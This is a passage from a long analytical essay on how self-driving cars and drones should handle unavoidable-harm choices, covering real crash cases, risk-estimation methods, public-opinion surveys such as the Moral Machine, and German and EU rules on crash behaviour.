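The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) argues that a human driver faces a real trolley problem only if the driver notices the coming collision early enough to consider other paths, the only other path leads to another fatal collision, and the driver reacts in time to take it. The article calls this combination vanishingly unlikely and adds that no such crash appears in the news or in court decisions. In Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed* (2016), Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, said that Google's cars had never had to choose between a pram and a grandmother. He thought such a choice would usually mean that the software had made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*,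 by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, concludes that trolley dilemmas are too contrived to inform engineering or policy.

None of this is a direct count of how often dilemmas occur. Two of the three conditions depend on how fast a human reacts, and a computer that brakes within 0.2 seconds will meet them more often. The condition about a second fatal collision is also stricter than unavoidable harm, which requires only a substantial risk on every path. News reports would not reveal most dilemmas either, because when a driver brakes and hits a pedestrian, newspapers report the collision but not what was on either side of the car.

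Company documents don't help much either. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) describes a 2021 review in which Martinho and colleagues found no mention of trolley problems in manufacturers' reports, although General Motors, Nvidia and AutoX all discussed difficult "edge cases". Nuro, which builds delivery vehicles, did write that an unoccupied vehicle facing an unavoidable collision could put people's safety before its contents, but this is an easier case because there are no passengers to harm.

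Nobody seems to have published a count of such choices in crash records or fleet logs. The closest substitute is Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which sorts 78 crashes of driverless Waymo cars between August 2025 and March 2026. Each caused an injury or set off an airbag.

| How the crash happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
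| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Another road user ran into a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Other vehicles crashed without touching the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault mixed or unclear | 4 |

Understanding AI was assessing fault, but its list also shows that many of the crashes posed no dilemma. In 24 of the rear-end crashes, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, so its planner had nothing to decide. A few others came closer to a dilemma. Six Waymos were hit from behind while yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle, and one in Phoenix braked and changed lanes for a dog before another vehicle hit it. In those cases, protecting whoever was in front added some risk for the people behind. The Munich planner makes such trade-offs all the time, but nothing suggests that the Waymo had to hurt one or the other.

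Crashes with oncoming vehicles are harder to classify. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report of a collision in Los Angeles in September 2026. An SUV crossed three lanes of traffic towards the Waymo, which began to slow down. The SUV hit it head-on and pushed it back into a streetlight, and the SUV's driver went to hospital. Waymo doesn't mention in the report whether its car could have steered onto the kerb or whether anyone was standing there. Companies report what a car did but not which paths it rejected, so the car could have faced a dilemma without anyone outside Waymo knowing.

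Even if none of the 78 crashes involved a choice between victims, that would tell us little about how often such choices arise. Understanding AI estimates that Waymo drove at least 100 million miles in that period. When an event hasn't happened in 100 million miles, a standard statistical rule gives an upper limit on its true rate of about three per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence. That limit allows up to 360,000 dilemmas a year in the 12 trillion miles that Freewheeling cites for all driving. The real number could be close to zero, but Waymo's record so far isn't enough to rule out 360,000.

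Fleet logs would be a better source, because they include near misses. Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025), who work at Nuro, take conflicts that sensors recorded on real roads and simulate how else they could have gone. They identify who started the conflict and when the other party reacted, vary the paths, and convert the speeds at impact into probable injury or damage, so that a near miss counts as a fraction of a collision. But their method covers conflicts between two road users, and a choice between victims usually involves at least three. Someone would have to extend it before it could count cases like the pedestrian, the cyclist and the tree.

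### Injury crashes per mile

Waymo's latest safety figures, released on 24 September 2026, cover more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo wrote the analysis itself, and compares its record with what it describes as human crash benchmarks for surface streets.

| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
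|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% lower |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93% lower |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 86% lower |
| Injury crash involving a motorcyclist | 82% lower |

Waymo puts the first reduction at 841 crashes. This implies human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over the same distance, and that Waymo's cars had about 185, or one every 1.5 million miles.

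The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, reached a similar conclusion. Its study *Rise of the machines* found that driverless Waymos were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often. The comparison is difficult because about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, while companies running driverless cars had to report even a scraped undercarriage until 2025. An uncorrected comparison would therefore understate Waymo's advantage.

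Readers can infer little about the rest of the industry from these figures. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) points out that most companies don't disclose how far their vehicles travel. Without that mileage, nobody can calculate their crash rates.

Injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by more than injury crashes as a whole in Waymo's figures, so there is no sign that the fleet became safer overall by putting pedestrians at greater risk. But a fleet can have a very low crash rate and still choose badly in the rare emergency where it has a choice, and 185 crashes of all kinds are too few to show whether Waymo's does.

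### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, records that the road was dry and the street lights were working.

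The timeline below combines accounts from Smart Cities Dive and the article *Blind Spot*. The distances assume a steady 40 mph (64 km/h), the car's speed shortly before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Distance | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 100 m | Detected the woman, then repeatedly changed its classification of her |
| 1.5 | 27 m | Planned to swerve around her as a stationary object, then dropped the plan on identifying a moving bicycle |
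| 1.2 | 21 m | Recognised that a collision was imminent |
| 0.2 | 4 m | Alerted the human operator that the car was slowing down |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it never calculated that she was walking into the car's path. Smart Cities Dive reports that the software had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Such crossings were easy to foresee on that road. The NTSB found that the central median had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a footpath, next to signs telling people not to cross, and that the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 m) away.

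With the brakes from the running case, a car doing 40 mph stops in about 24 m, including the 0.2-second delay. Hard braking 1.5 seconds before impact would have stopped the car before it reached her, and starting 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to about 13 mph (21 km/h). The car did not brake hard at either point. Uber's developers had disabled its emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, and the Volvo's factory-fitted collision avoidance was designed to switch off during tests. Uber relied on the operator to intervene.

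The car had a harmless option for more than four seconds, so this was not a dilemma. The software failed to recognise what it had detected or predict what it would do, and the people who set up the test had removed the functions that might have compensated for that failure.

### San Francisco and Scottsdale

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. According to Understanding AI, the robotaxi braked hard but stopped with her underneath it, then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) leaves out the first stop and describes the car as rolling to the kerb when a human driver would probably have halted. The woman survived and received a settlement of roughly $10 million. California regulators fined Cruise for being less than truthful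 about the crash, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, closed it in December 2024.

It is unclear whether any path would have missed the woman. The second movement is easier to judge, because the car had already stopped and could have stayed where it was. Clearing the road is sensible after most collisions, but here it caused further injury because the woman was under the car.

Two years later, a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, made the opposite mistake. A teenager opened the door and got out while the car was travelling at 35 mph. It braked hard, ran over his foot at 4 mph and came to rest on it. The car stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency services lifted it off. His foot wasn't broken. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's engineers had learned from the Cruise crash to keep a car still after a collision.

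In both cases the right action depended on where the person was relative to the wheels. Scottsdale is the closest of these incidents to a choice between two harms, because rolling off the trapped foot or staying on it might each cause some injury. But unlike in the usual trolley case, only one person was at risk, and there was time to telephone for advice.

### Santa Monica, January 2026

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked round its front and crossed quickly, emerging from behind a large SUV. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked, struck her near its right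 headlight and stopped almost immediately. She had minor injuries.

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both slowed at 8 m/s², as in the running case, the human driver would have started braking 2 m later than the Waymo, or about a quarter of a second later at 17 mph.

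The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only 40 feet (12 m) earlier, and the car had left it less than two seconds before. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes a distance proportional to 15² = 225. A car that hit the girl at 6 mph after braking from 17 mph would therefore have stopped short of her from 15 mph, whatever the strength of its brakes. This assumes that it reacted equally quickly and that she appeared at the same distance.

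Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, objects to the comparison with Waymo's model driver. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he explains that the model measures only how a driver reacts once the child is visible. A careful driver would have slowed down beforehand, because it is normal for children to run out between cars at school drop-off time. He applies the same reasoning to a Zoox robotaxi that hit an opening car door six days earlier. Zoox called the contact unavoidable, but a human who had just seen someone park might have slowed down or moved over in the lane.

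Koopman has the stronger argument. Waymo's figures make it likely that the car braked better than a person would have, but they don't establish that 17 mph was the right speed. The US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), is investigating whether the car was appropriately cautious near a school, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB had not announced a probable cause by September 2026.

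Nobody had to choose between victims here either. The car was empty, and driving more slowly would have endangered no one.

### London, June 2026

On 27 June 2026 a Waymo driven by a human collided with an oncoming motorcycle while turning right off the Old Kent Road in London. A photograph spread online as supposed proof that driverless cars are dangerous. Waymo told the journalist James O'Malley that one of its staff was operating the car manually, that the collision happened at low speed, and that the rider walked away and declined an ambulance. O'Malley (2026) understands that the software had been driving until the car stopped in traffic, when the driver took over and pulled out.

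That account comes from the company, and a police report could still contradict it. If it is right, the crash provides no evidence about how the software chooses. The driver also could have avoided harm by waiting for the motorcycle to pass.

Journalists and investigators picked out these crashes because they were alarming. If cars often had to choose whom to hit, that choice should appear first in crashes like these, but none of them involved one. There are too few incidents to tell how rare such choices are, but they suggest that speed, prediction and behaviour after a crash deserve more engineering effort than the choice of victim.

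### Where a failing drone comes down

Unlike cars, aircraft can't stop where they are. A multirotor drone that loses all power at 120 m hits the ground in about five seconds and can't steer on the way down, so its operator has to make the choice beforehand by planning a route that avoids crowds. A fixed-wing drone can glide. If it travels 10 m forward for every metre it drops, then from 120 m it can reach sites more than a kilometre away, and its software has time to compare them.

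A common way to compare landing sites is to multiply the area that the crash would sweep by the number of people per square metre. The result is the expected number of people hit, and the software can then multiply it by the chance that the impact would be fatal, with a reduction for people in buildings or vehicles. Suppose a drone would sweep 20 m² and can reach two sites, with these invented figures:

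| Site | People present | Area | Expected number hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports field | 30 | 10,000 m² | 0.06 |
| School playground, average over the day | 15 | 6,000 m² | 0.05 |
| School playground, at break time | 300 | 6,000 m² | 1.00 |

A drone using the daily average would choose the playground. If it arrived at break time, it would hit one child on average, almost 17 times the expected number on the sports field. The sum is easy, but whether its answer is sensible depends on the population data, so a camera that could see the children would help more than a better ethical theory.

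The choice itself resembles the one between options B and C more closely than any choice in the car crashes, since every site may carry some risk. It is easier in one respect, because the software compares densities of strangers and has no passenger whose interests compete with theirs. The unmanned aircraft that Dennis and her colleagues verified handled the same problem by ranking types of harm. Their ranking would place an empty road above any field with people in it, but it could not distinguish a field with 30 people from one with 300.

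### How a planner estimates risk

Media versions of the tunnel problem often give the car two options, both almost certain to kill, as Goodall notes in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020). A real planner has to estimate how likely each collision is and how bad it would be.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, set out one way to do this. Their method has four steps:

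1. It covers the outline of each vehicle with overlapping circles, because overlaps between circles are quick to calculate.
2. It describes the other road user's position, direction and speed as bell curves around a best guess.
3. It adds up the probability of every combination in which a circle of one vehicle overlaps a circle of the other.
4. It weights each combination by a severity, which depends on the speeds, the masses and which parts of the vehicles touch.

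When each vehicle is represented by three circles, one estimate takes 0.43 milliseconds on a laptop. A planner has a tenth of a second, which is enough to evaluate many paths, so computing time is not the main obstacle.

The method's assumptions are more of a problem. It treats the car's own position and speed as known exactly, which is reasonable in normal driving. But in an emergency swerve at the limit of the tyres' grip, the car's path may be among the least certain things in the scene. The method also treats errors in position, direction and speed as independent. If the software mistakes a turning cyclist for one going straight, all three will be wrong together.

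The severity model is cruder still. For a head-on collision it uses the sum of the squared speeds, and for a rear-end collision the difference between them. The energy that goes into crushing two vehicles that end up moving together depends instead on the square of the speed at which they close on each other. Two of the paper's test cases have one car at 15 m/s and the other at 5 m/s:

| Collision | Speed term in the model | Closing speed, squared |
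|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 15² + 5² = 250 | 20² = 400 |
| Rear-end | 15² − 5² = 200 | 10² = 100 |

Measured by crushing energy, the head-on collision is four times as severe as the rear-end one. In the model it is only 1.25 times as severe, before weighting for which parts of the vehicles touch. Tolksdorf and colleagues set those weights by hand, at 20 for a front hitting the middle of another vehicle, 5 for two fronts and 1 for everything else. They present this severity model as an example and recommend better ones for future work. A planner that used it unchanged would too readily swerve into oncoming traffic to avoid the car ahead.

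The paper shows that the method is fast and ranks collisions as its designers intended. It doesn't compare the estimates with real crashes, so it doesn't show how large the errors would be on the road. In an example from *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022), a car carrying two people must either hit a barrier or steer into two pedestrians. The paper gives all four people equal weight, so under its utilitarian rule the predicted injuries alone determine who gets hurt. Machine learning may not supply accurate predictions soon because, as *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out, crashes are scarce in the training data.

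### How small an error changes the choice

In the running case, the swerve towards the cyclist (option B) has a total risk of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the swerve towards the tree (option C) has a total risk of 0.13. If the chance of hitting the cyclist is 0.22 instead of 0.20, option B's total rises to 0.132 and option C has the lowest total. Raising the cyclist's chance of death if hit from 0.60 to 0.66 has the same effect, as does lowering the passenger's chance of death from 0.10 to 0.088.

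A difference of 0.02 corresponds to a few centimetres. Suppose the predicted gap between the car and the cyclist is 42 cm, and the error in that prediction follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 cm. The chance of a collision is then 0.20. Reducing the predicted gap by 3.5 cm raises it to 0.22. The planner's estimate of the gap would have to be accurate to within about 3.5 cm to establish which option has the lower total.

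Errors in several inputs add up. If the six numbers behind options B and C each had an independent error of about 20%, the planner would rank the two options in the wrong order roughly 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Engineers often respond to uncertainty by overestimating risk. Tolksdorf and colleagues do this on purpose by covering the vehicle with circles that always extend slightly beyond it. Their test car is 5 m long and 2.2 m wide, and the smallest three equal circles in a row that cover it extend about 28 cm beyond each side. In ordinary driving, this margin only makes the car leave a bit more room, but when every option carries a risk, it can change which one the car chooses. The next table narrows every gap in the running case by 28 cm and keeps the 50 cm standard deviation.

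| Option | Original total risk | Total risk with the extra margin |
|---|---|---|
| A. Brake in lane | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| B. Swerve left | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| C. Swerve right | 0.13 | 0.17 |

Option B goes from best to worst. An extra margin has little effect on a collision that was already 90% likely, but it nearly doubles the chance of one that the car would probably have avoided. Cautious estimates therefore count against options that rely on a near miss. This makes the use of circles a policy choice, and perhaps a good one, but the engineer who made it was probably thinking about computing time.

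### Planners, braking rules and governors

People who favour risk-distributing planners can fairly reply that mistakes are most common when two options are nearly equal in expected harm, so they add little to the total. If the true chance of hitting the cyclist is 0.22, choosing option B adds only 0.002 to the expected number of deaths. Over many journeys, a planner that is right on average would still reduce harm. For the cyclist, though, the mistake means a 13% risk of death instead of none, and a company could hardly justify it to the family by citing an estimate that a few centimetres would have reversed. The reply also depends on errors being random, but the bulging circles and the weak head-on term would skew the estimates in the same direction in every car of the fleet.

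The incidents give more support to the duty of care. Slowing down or braking earlier would probably have prevented the deaths or injuries in Tempe and Santa Monica, without requiring the car to compare victims. But the duty also depends on good prediction, because a car can't slow down for a school at drop-off time unless it recognises the situation. Someone also has to decide how slow is slow enough when the sign says 25 mph. Sam Anthony and Julian De Freitas doubt that cars will face forced choices, but they accept in Axios that developers may teach cars to prioritise detecting and avoiding pedestrians over parked cars. Setting that priority is also an ethical choice, and it affects every journey.

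An ethical governor would have helped little in Tempe if it had received the same shifting classifications as the planner. A cruder safeguard that braked for any solid object in the car's path could have saved the woman's life. But Uber had reasons for switching such functions off, and a governor that often intervened without cause might be switched off too.

Governors look more useful after a collision, when there is time to apply a rule with exceptions. Such a rule might require the car to stay still after hitting someone, unless a wheel is resting on the person. In that case, the car would contact emergency services and move only as they direct. In San Francisco this rule would have kept the car where it was, and in Scottsdale it might have freed the teenager sooner. The car would need sensors that can detect a person beneath it.

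Critics who prefer fixed safety functions to ethical rules can point out that the Tempe crash was a failure of ordinary emergency braking. The Cruise crash fits their view less well, because the car dragged a woman along the road while pulling over after a collision, which is a simple fixed behaviour with no ethical reasoning in it.

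## Who should set the rule: public opinion, the maker or the law

Lower speeds and better detection make dilemmas rarer, but someone still has to decide what a car does in those that remain. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) named three groups who could decide: car buyers, the companies that program the cars, and governments. Psychologists have asked the public what it wants, and lawmakers in Germany and the European Union have settled part of the question.

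### What people approve of and what they would buy

Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys of US residents in 2015. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one.

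The other four surveys also asked about buying such cars or making them compulsory. The answers are on scales that run up to 100.

| Participants | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 259 | How likely are you to buy the car, if you imagine a relative riding with you? | 50 if it protects its passengers, 19 if it minimises deaths |
| 267 | How would you share 100 points among different algorithms? | One that kills its passenger to save ten got 50 for morality, 50 as a car for other people and 33 as a car to buy |
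| 376 | Should the law enforce the sacrifice? | Below 50 on average in every case, and at most about 40 |
| 393 | How likely are you to consider buying the car? | 59 without government regulation, 21 with it |

These answers fit Gogoll and Müller's prediction that people would choose the selfish setting if they could. They also count against the single compulsory setting that Gogoll and Müller propose as a remedy. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths could lead to more deaths than it prevented if it put people off a safer technology.

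The warning depends on what people said in 2015 that they would buy, when hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car. Bonnefon and colleagues accept that attitudes may change. The warning also applies less to robotaxis, because passengers hail a ride without choosing the car's software.

In the running case, the 23% figure suggests that most people would reject option C, the swerve towards the tree. The fourth survey also counts against option B, since a car that swerved into one pedestrian to save another received few points. But every death in these surveys was certain. In option C, the passenger's risk of death is 0.09, half the 0.18 that the pedestrian faces if the car brakes, and none of the six surveys included a trade-off like that.

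### Forty million decisions

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, put similar dilemmas on a public website and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. About 2.3 million people took part, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*.

In each dilemma, a car could stay on course or swerve, and either choice killed one group of one to five characters and spared another. The software varied nine features: species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. Because several features changed together, Awad and colleagues could estimate how much each one affected the choice. The probability of sparing a young group was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing an old one, which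 means that users choosing between the two spared the young about three times in four.

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak.

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found that they fell into three groups. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in an Eastern group that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia than in a Western group of North America and much of Europe. It was strongest in a Southern group made up of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. People in the Southern group also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people.

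People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. If the Munich planner's responsibility term followed public opinion, the planner would give less weight to a jaywalker's safety in some countries than in others.

The participants chose to visit the site, so the sample is not representative despite its size. The characters' identities and deaths were also certain in the scenarios, which Awad and colleagues call technologically unrealistic. They do not ask lawmakers to follow the results, but they expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. Bonnefon, who worked on the experiment, later explained that the team included social status to show the limits of using such surveys for policy.

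### Asking about equality

A survey that only asks which group a car should kill gives participants no direct way to say that the car should ignore age. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested the effect of adding an equal-treatment option with 2,352 people in the US and the UK. Some had to choose which group the car should kill, while others could also answer that it should treat both groups equally. Among those who had to choose, 87.7% saved women over men, but 97.9% of those given the extra option preferred equal treatment. In another survey, 89.9% of 993 people preferred a car that ignored personal features to one that used them.

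The Moral Machine team, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, objected to the wording in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* because the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. In another survey by Bigman and Gray, with more neutral wording, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

Awad and colleagues had also let users set a slider for each preference, with equal treatment in the middle. Among 585,531 users, the most common position still favoured one side for species, number, age and lawfulness. The most common position for social status was the middle, although the same users had favoured people of high status in the dilemmas. However, each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have influenced where people left it.

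The evidence against ranking people by sex, fitness or status is therefore strong, while the evidence on age depends on how the question is asked. "Treat them equally" is also an incomplete instruction, because in the running case it could mean drawing lots, ignoring who the three people are, or giving them risks that are as similar as possible.

Saving the larger group is the preference that matters most for the law, and researchers disagree about how robust it is. Paulo and Kirchmair cite Bigman and Gray as finding that, when people could choose equal treatment, 81.6% still wanted to save as many lives as possible and only 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer reports that the supplementary data show the two figures reversed.

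Other evidence favours Paulo and Kirchmair. Awad and colleagues compared the supplementary tables and write that equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about how many people to save. Bigman and Gray also write that only the answers about lawfulness changed substantially between their first survey and their second, the one Hölzer cites. That would be untrue if support for saving more people had collapsed.

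None of this shows how people would divide a risk. When Geisslinger surveyed people about that, the participants, mostly young men, gave weight to the worst-off person as well as to the total risk.

### What German law permits

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission of 14 people to write ethical rules for automated driving. They included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, two car company executives and a Catholic bishop. Their report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. Under these rules, cars must put human life before animals and property. In an unavoidable accident, they may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

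The rule on numbers is harder to follow. It prohibits offsetting victims against one another, then adds that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". The commission's reasoning has three steps:

1. When engineers write the software, nobody knows who will be in which position. A program that minimises the number of victims could be in everyone's interest if it lowers each person's risk equally, much as compulsory vaccination can be.
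2. This does not make it permissible to sacrifice one person to save several. The commission refers to a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected the sacrifice of innocent people on a hijacked aircraft.
3. If several people are already in immediate danger, it may be reasonable to choose the action that costs the fewest lives. The members could not agree on this and asked for more research.

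The condition in the first step would be hard to meet. Cyclists often ride alone, while bus passengers travel in groups, so a program that favoured larger groups would lower the risk to bus passengers more than the risk to cyclists.

The commission also ruled that people involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. That appears to exclude option B, if a cyclist on the road counts as uninvolved. The commission does not require option C, because it holds that car users have no duty to give up their lives for others. Braking fits its rules best, although the commission never says so.

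Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving turned part of this into law. A car's accident-avoidance system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If it cannot avoid harm, it must give human life the highest priority. If every alternative would harm human life, it may not weight people by personal characteristics. The act leaves out the commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another and its permission to reduce the number of injuries. A 2022 decree added that cars must not prioritize protecting their occupants over protecting other people. Lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule", after a Mercedes representative said the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first.

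### What the EU regulation permits

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has similar rules for fully automated vehicles that operate in a fixed area, on a fixed route or in a car park. Four points in its Annex II apply to unavoidable harm:

- **Point 2.1.1** requires the car to brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions, and to minimise risks to its occupants and other road users.
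- **Point 2.1.1.1** forbids any weighting by personal characteristics when the alternatives all put human life at risk.
- **Point 2.1.1.2** forbids subordinating the protection of people outside the car to the protection of those inside.
- **Point 2.1.2** provides that the car's strategy should take the vulnerability of road users into account.

In the running case, they apply as follows:

| Point | A. Brake in lane | B. Swerve left | C. Swerve right |
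|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1.1, counting total risk | 0.18 | **0.12** | 0.13 |
| 2.1.1, counting the highest risk to one person | 0.18 | 0.12 | **0.09** |
| 2.1.1.1 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2.1.1.2 | Allowed, unless the aim is to favour the passenger | Allowed, unless the aim is to favour the passenger | Allowed |
| 2.1.2 | Endangers a pedestrian | Endangers a cyclist | Moves most of the risk to the passenger |

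The bans in points 2.1.1.1 and 2.1.1.2 restrict the reasons for a choice more than the choice itself. A car that brakes because its software ranks the passenger above the pedestrian violates point 2.1.1.2, even though a car that always brakes would do the same thing and comply. An investigator would have to examine the software to tell the two cars apart. The European Commission requires the car to record when an emergency manoeuvre starts and, where appropriate, why, but not which other options its software evaluated.

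Point 2.1.1.2 also sets only an upper limit on the ethical knob: the passenger's risk cannot be given a weight above 1, but any lower weight is allowed. The car would steer towards the tree under some of the permitted weights and towards the cyclist under others, so either choice can be lawful.

Taking vulnerability into account could easily decide between options B and C. If the planner multiplied the risk to pedestrians and cyclists by more than 1.125, option C would have a lower total than option B. The regulation doesn't specify whether to use a multiplier or how large it should be. The estimate of the cyclist's chance of death if hit already reflects his lack of protection.

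Considering vulnerability can also conflict with the ban on using personal characteristics, since age makes an 80-year-old more fragile. The regulation elsewhere gives pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable road users, so it most likely means that a car may consider how someone is travelling but not their age.

A car can treat people unequally even if it isn't programmed to value some over others. Hölzer notes that children are harder to detect because they are small, and that a network trained on too few examples of a group may recognise its members less reliably. To correct this, engineers may have to label people by the same characteristics that the car must ignore when it chooses a path.

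The largest gap is over whether to add up the risks to different people. Suppose three pedestrians step out together, each with a 0.18 risk of death if the car brakes. The only alternative is to swerve towards a cyclist, whose risk would then be 0.20. If the car compares people one at a time, it should brake, because the cyclist's risk is higher than any single pedestrian's. If it adds up the risks, it should swerve, because the pedestrians' total is 0.54. The duty to "minimise risks" in point 2.1.1 fits either method, and point 2.1.1.1 doesn't forbid counting people, because the number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic.

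The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but left these four points unchanged. It mainly added an annex on automated valet parking, and this annex largely removes the dilemma by controlling speed. A car parking itself may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with anyone crossing or standing in its path. With the brakes from the running case, a car needs 6 m to stop from 30 km/h, so it must go slower wherever someone could step out closer than that. This strict rule is practical in a car park, where a slow car delays hardly anyone, but would be much harder to apply on a main road.

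### Who has the authority to decide

The argument for letting owners decide is that they may die as a result of the choice. The Ethics Commission describes a driver on a hillside road who sees children playing ahead and can either risk hitting them or drive off the cliff. In an automated car, the programmer makes that decision for the driver, and the commission worries that it would be paternalistic for the state to prescribe the answer.

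This is a good reason to let people accept more risk to protect others, but a poor reason to let them shift their risk onto a pedestrian. EU and German law now forbid that shift in the cars they cover. The reason also applies only weakly to robotaxi passengers, who don't own the car, and to children travelling with their parents.

Makers know best what their cars can detect and how accurately those cars can steer. Paulo and Kirchmair want regulation to leave engineers enough freedom to find good technical solutions. But makers earn their money from the people inside the car, and the surveys suggest that those people would pay for protection that puts others at greater risk. People outside the car have no say in the company's decisions.

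Paulo and Kirchmair want the law to decide, because legislators answer to pedestrians as well as passengers and can impose the same rule on every car. Their method compares public preferences with established moral theories. The better a policy fits both, the more support it has, and human rights settle unclear cases. Surveys disagree about age, for example, and utilitarians would favour the young while followers of Kant would reject any such distinction. The right not to suffer discrimination then decides the case in favour of ignoring age.

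Hölzer welcomes the role for public opinion but finds the method incomplete. It does not specify how much weight to give public preferences and moral theories, and human rights may exclude some policies without determining which of the rest to choose. This is a serious problem when deciding whether to save the larger group. Many people want to, but moral theories disagree, and in Germany the constitutional protection of human dignity weighs against it. Hölzer also asks whether cars would need different software for countries with different values.

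He defends his own proposal, braking by default, on the ground that the outcome of a swerve is too uncertain. He works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the review as a doctoral researcher and not on the company's behalf. He points to UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves in their lane while a person stays ready to take over. It permits an evasive manoeuvre only under three conditions:

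- The manoeuvre is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users.
- It does not cause a collision with another road user in the car's predicted path.
- It does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard.

These conditions are more precise than the EU's four points, and they count heavily against option B. They are less clear about option C, which puts the passenger at risk but lowers the total risk. Whether it is "at least as safe" depends on whether the car may add up different people's risks. If the car brakes by default, that question comes up less often, but someone still has to answer it whenever the car evaluates an exception.

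Legislators have the best claim to set the rule. Surveys can show them what people would accept, and engineers can explain what a car can count, but neither can authorise a company to endanger one person for the sake of three. Where the law sets no rule, each maker sets its own by choosing what its planner adds up. The Ethics Commission wanted the guidance for programming these cars to be made public and reviewed by an independent body, which would at least let people on the road find out what the makers had chosen.

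## How vehicles and robots are assured, and where a governor would fit

A regulator can learn what a car will do in an emergency by testing the car or by examining its maker's evidence. Tests can't cover every emergency, so the newest international rules rely mostly on the maker's evidence, which inspectors can question. None of these rules requires an ethical governor, but a maker that used one would have to justify it as part of the same evidence.

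### The new UN rules

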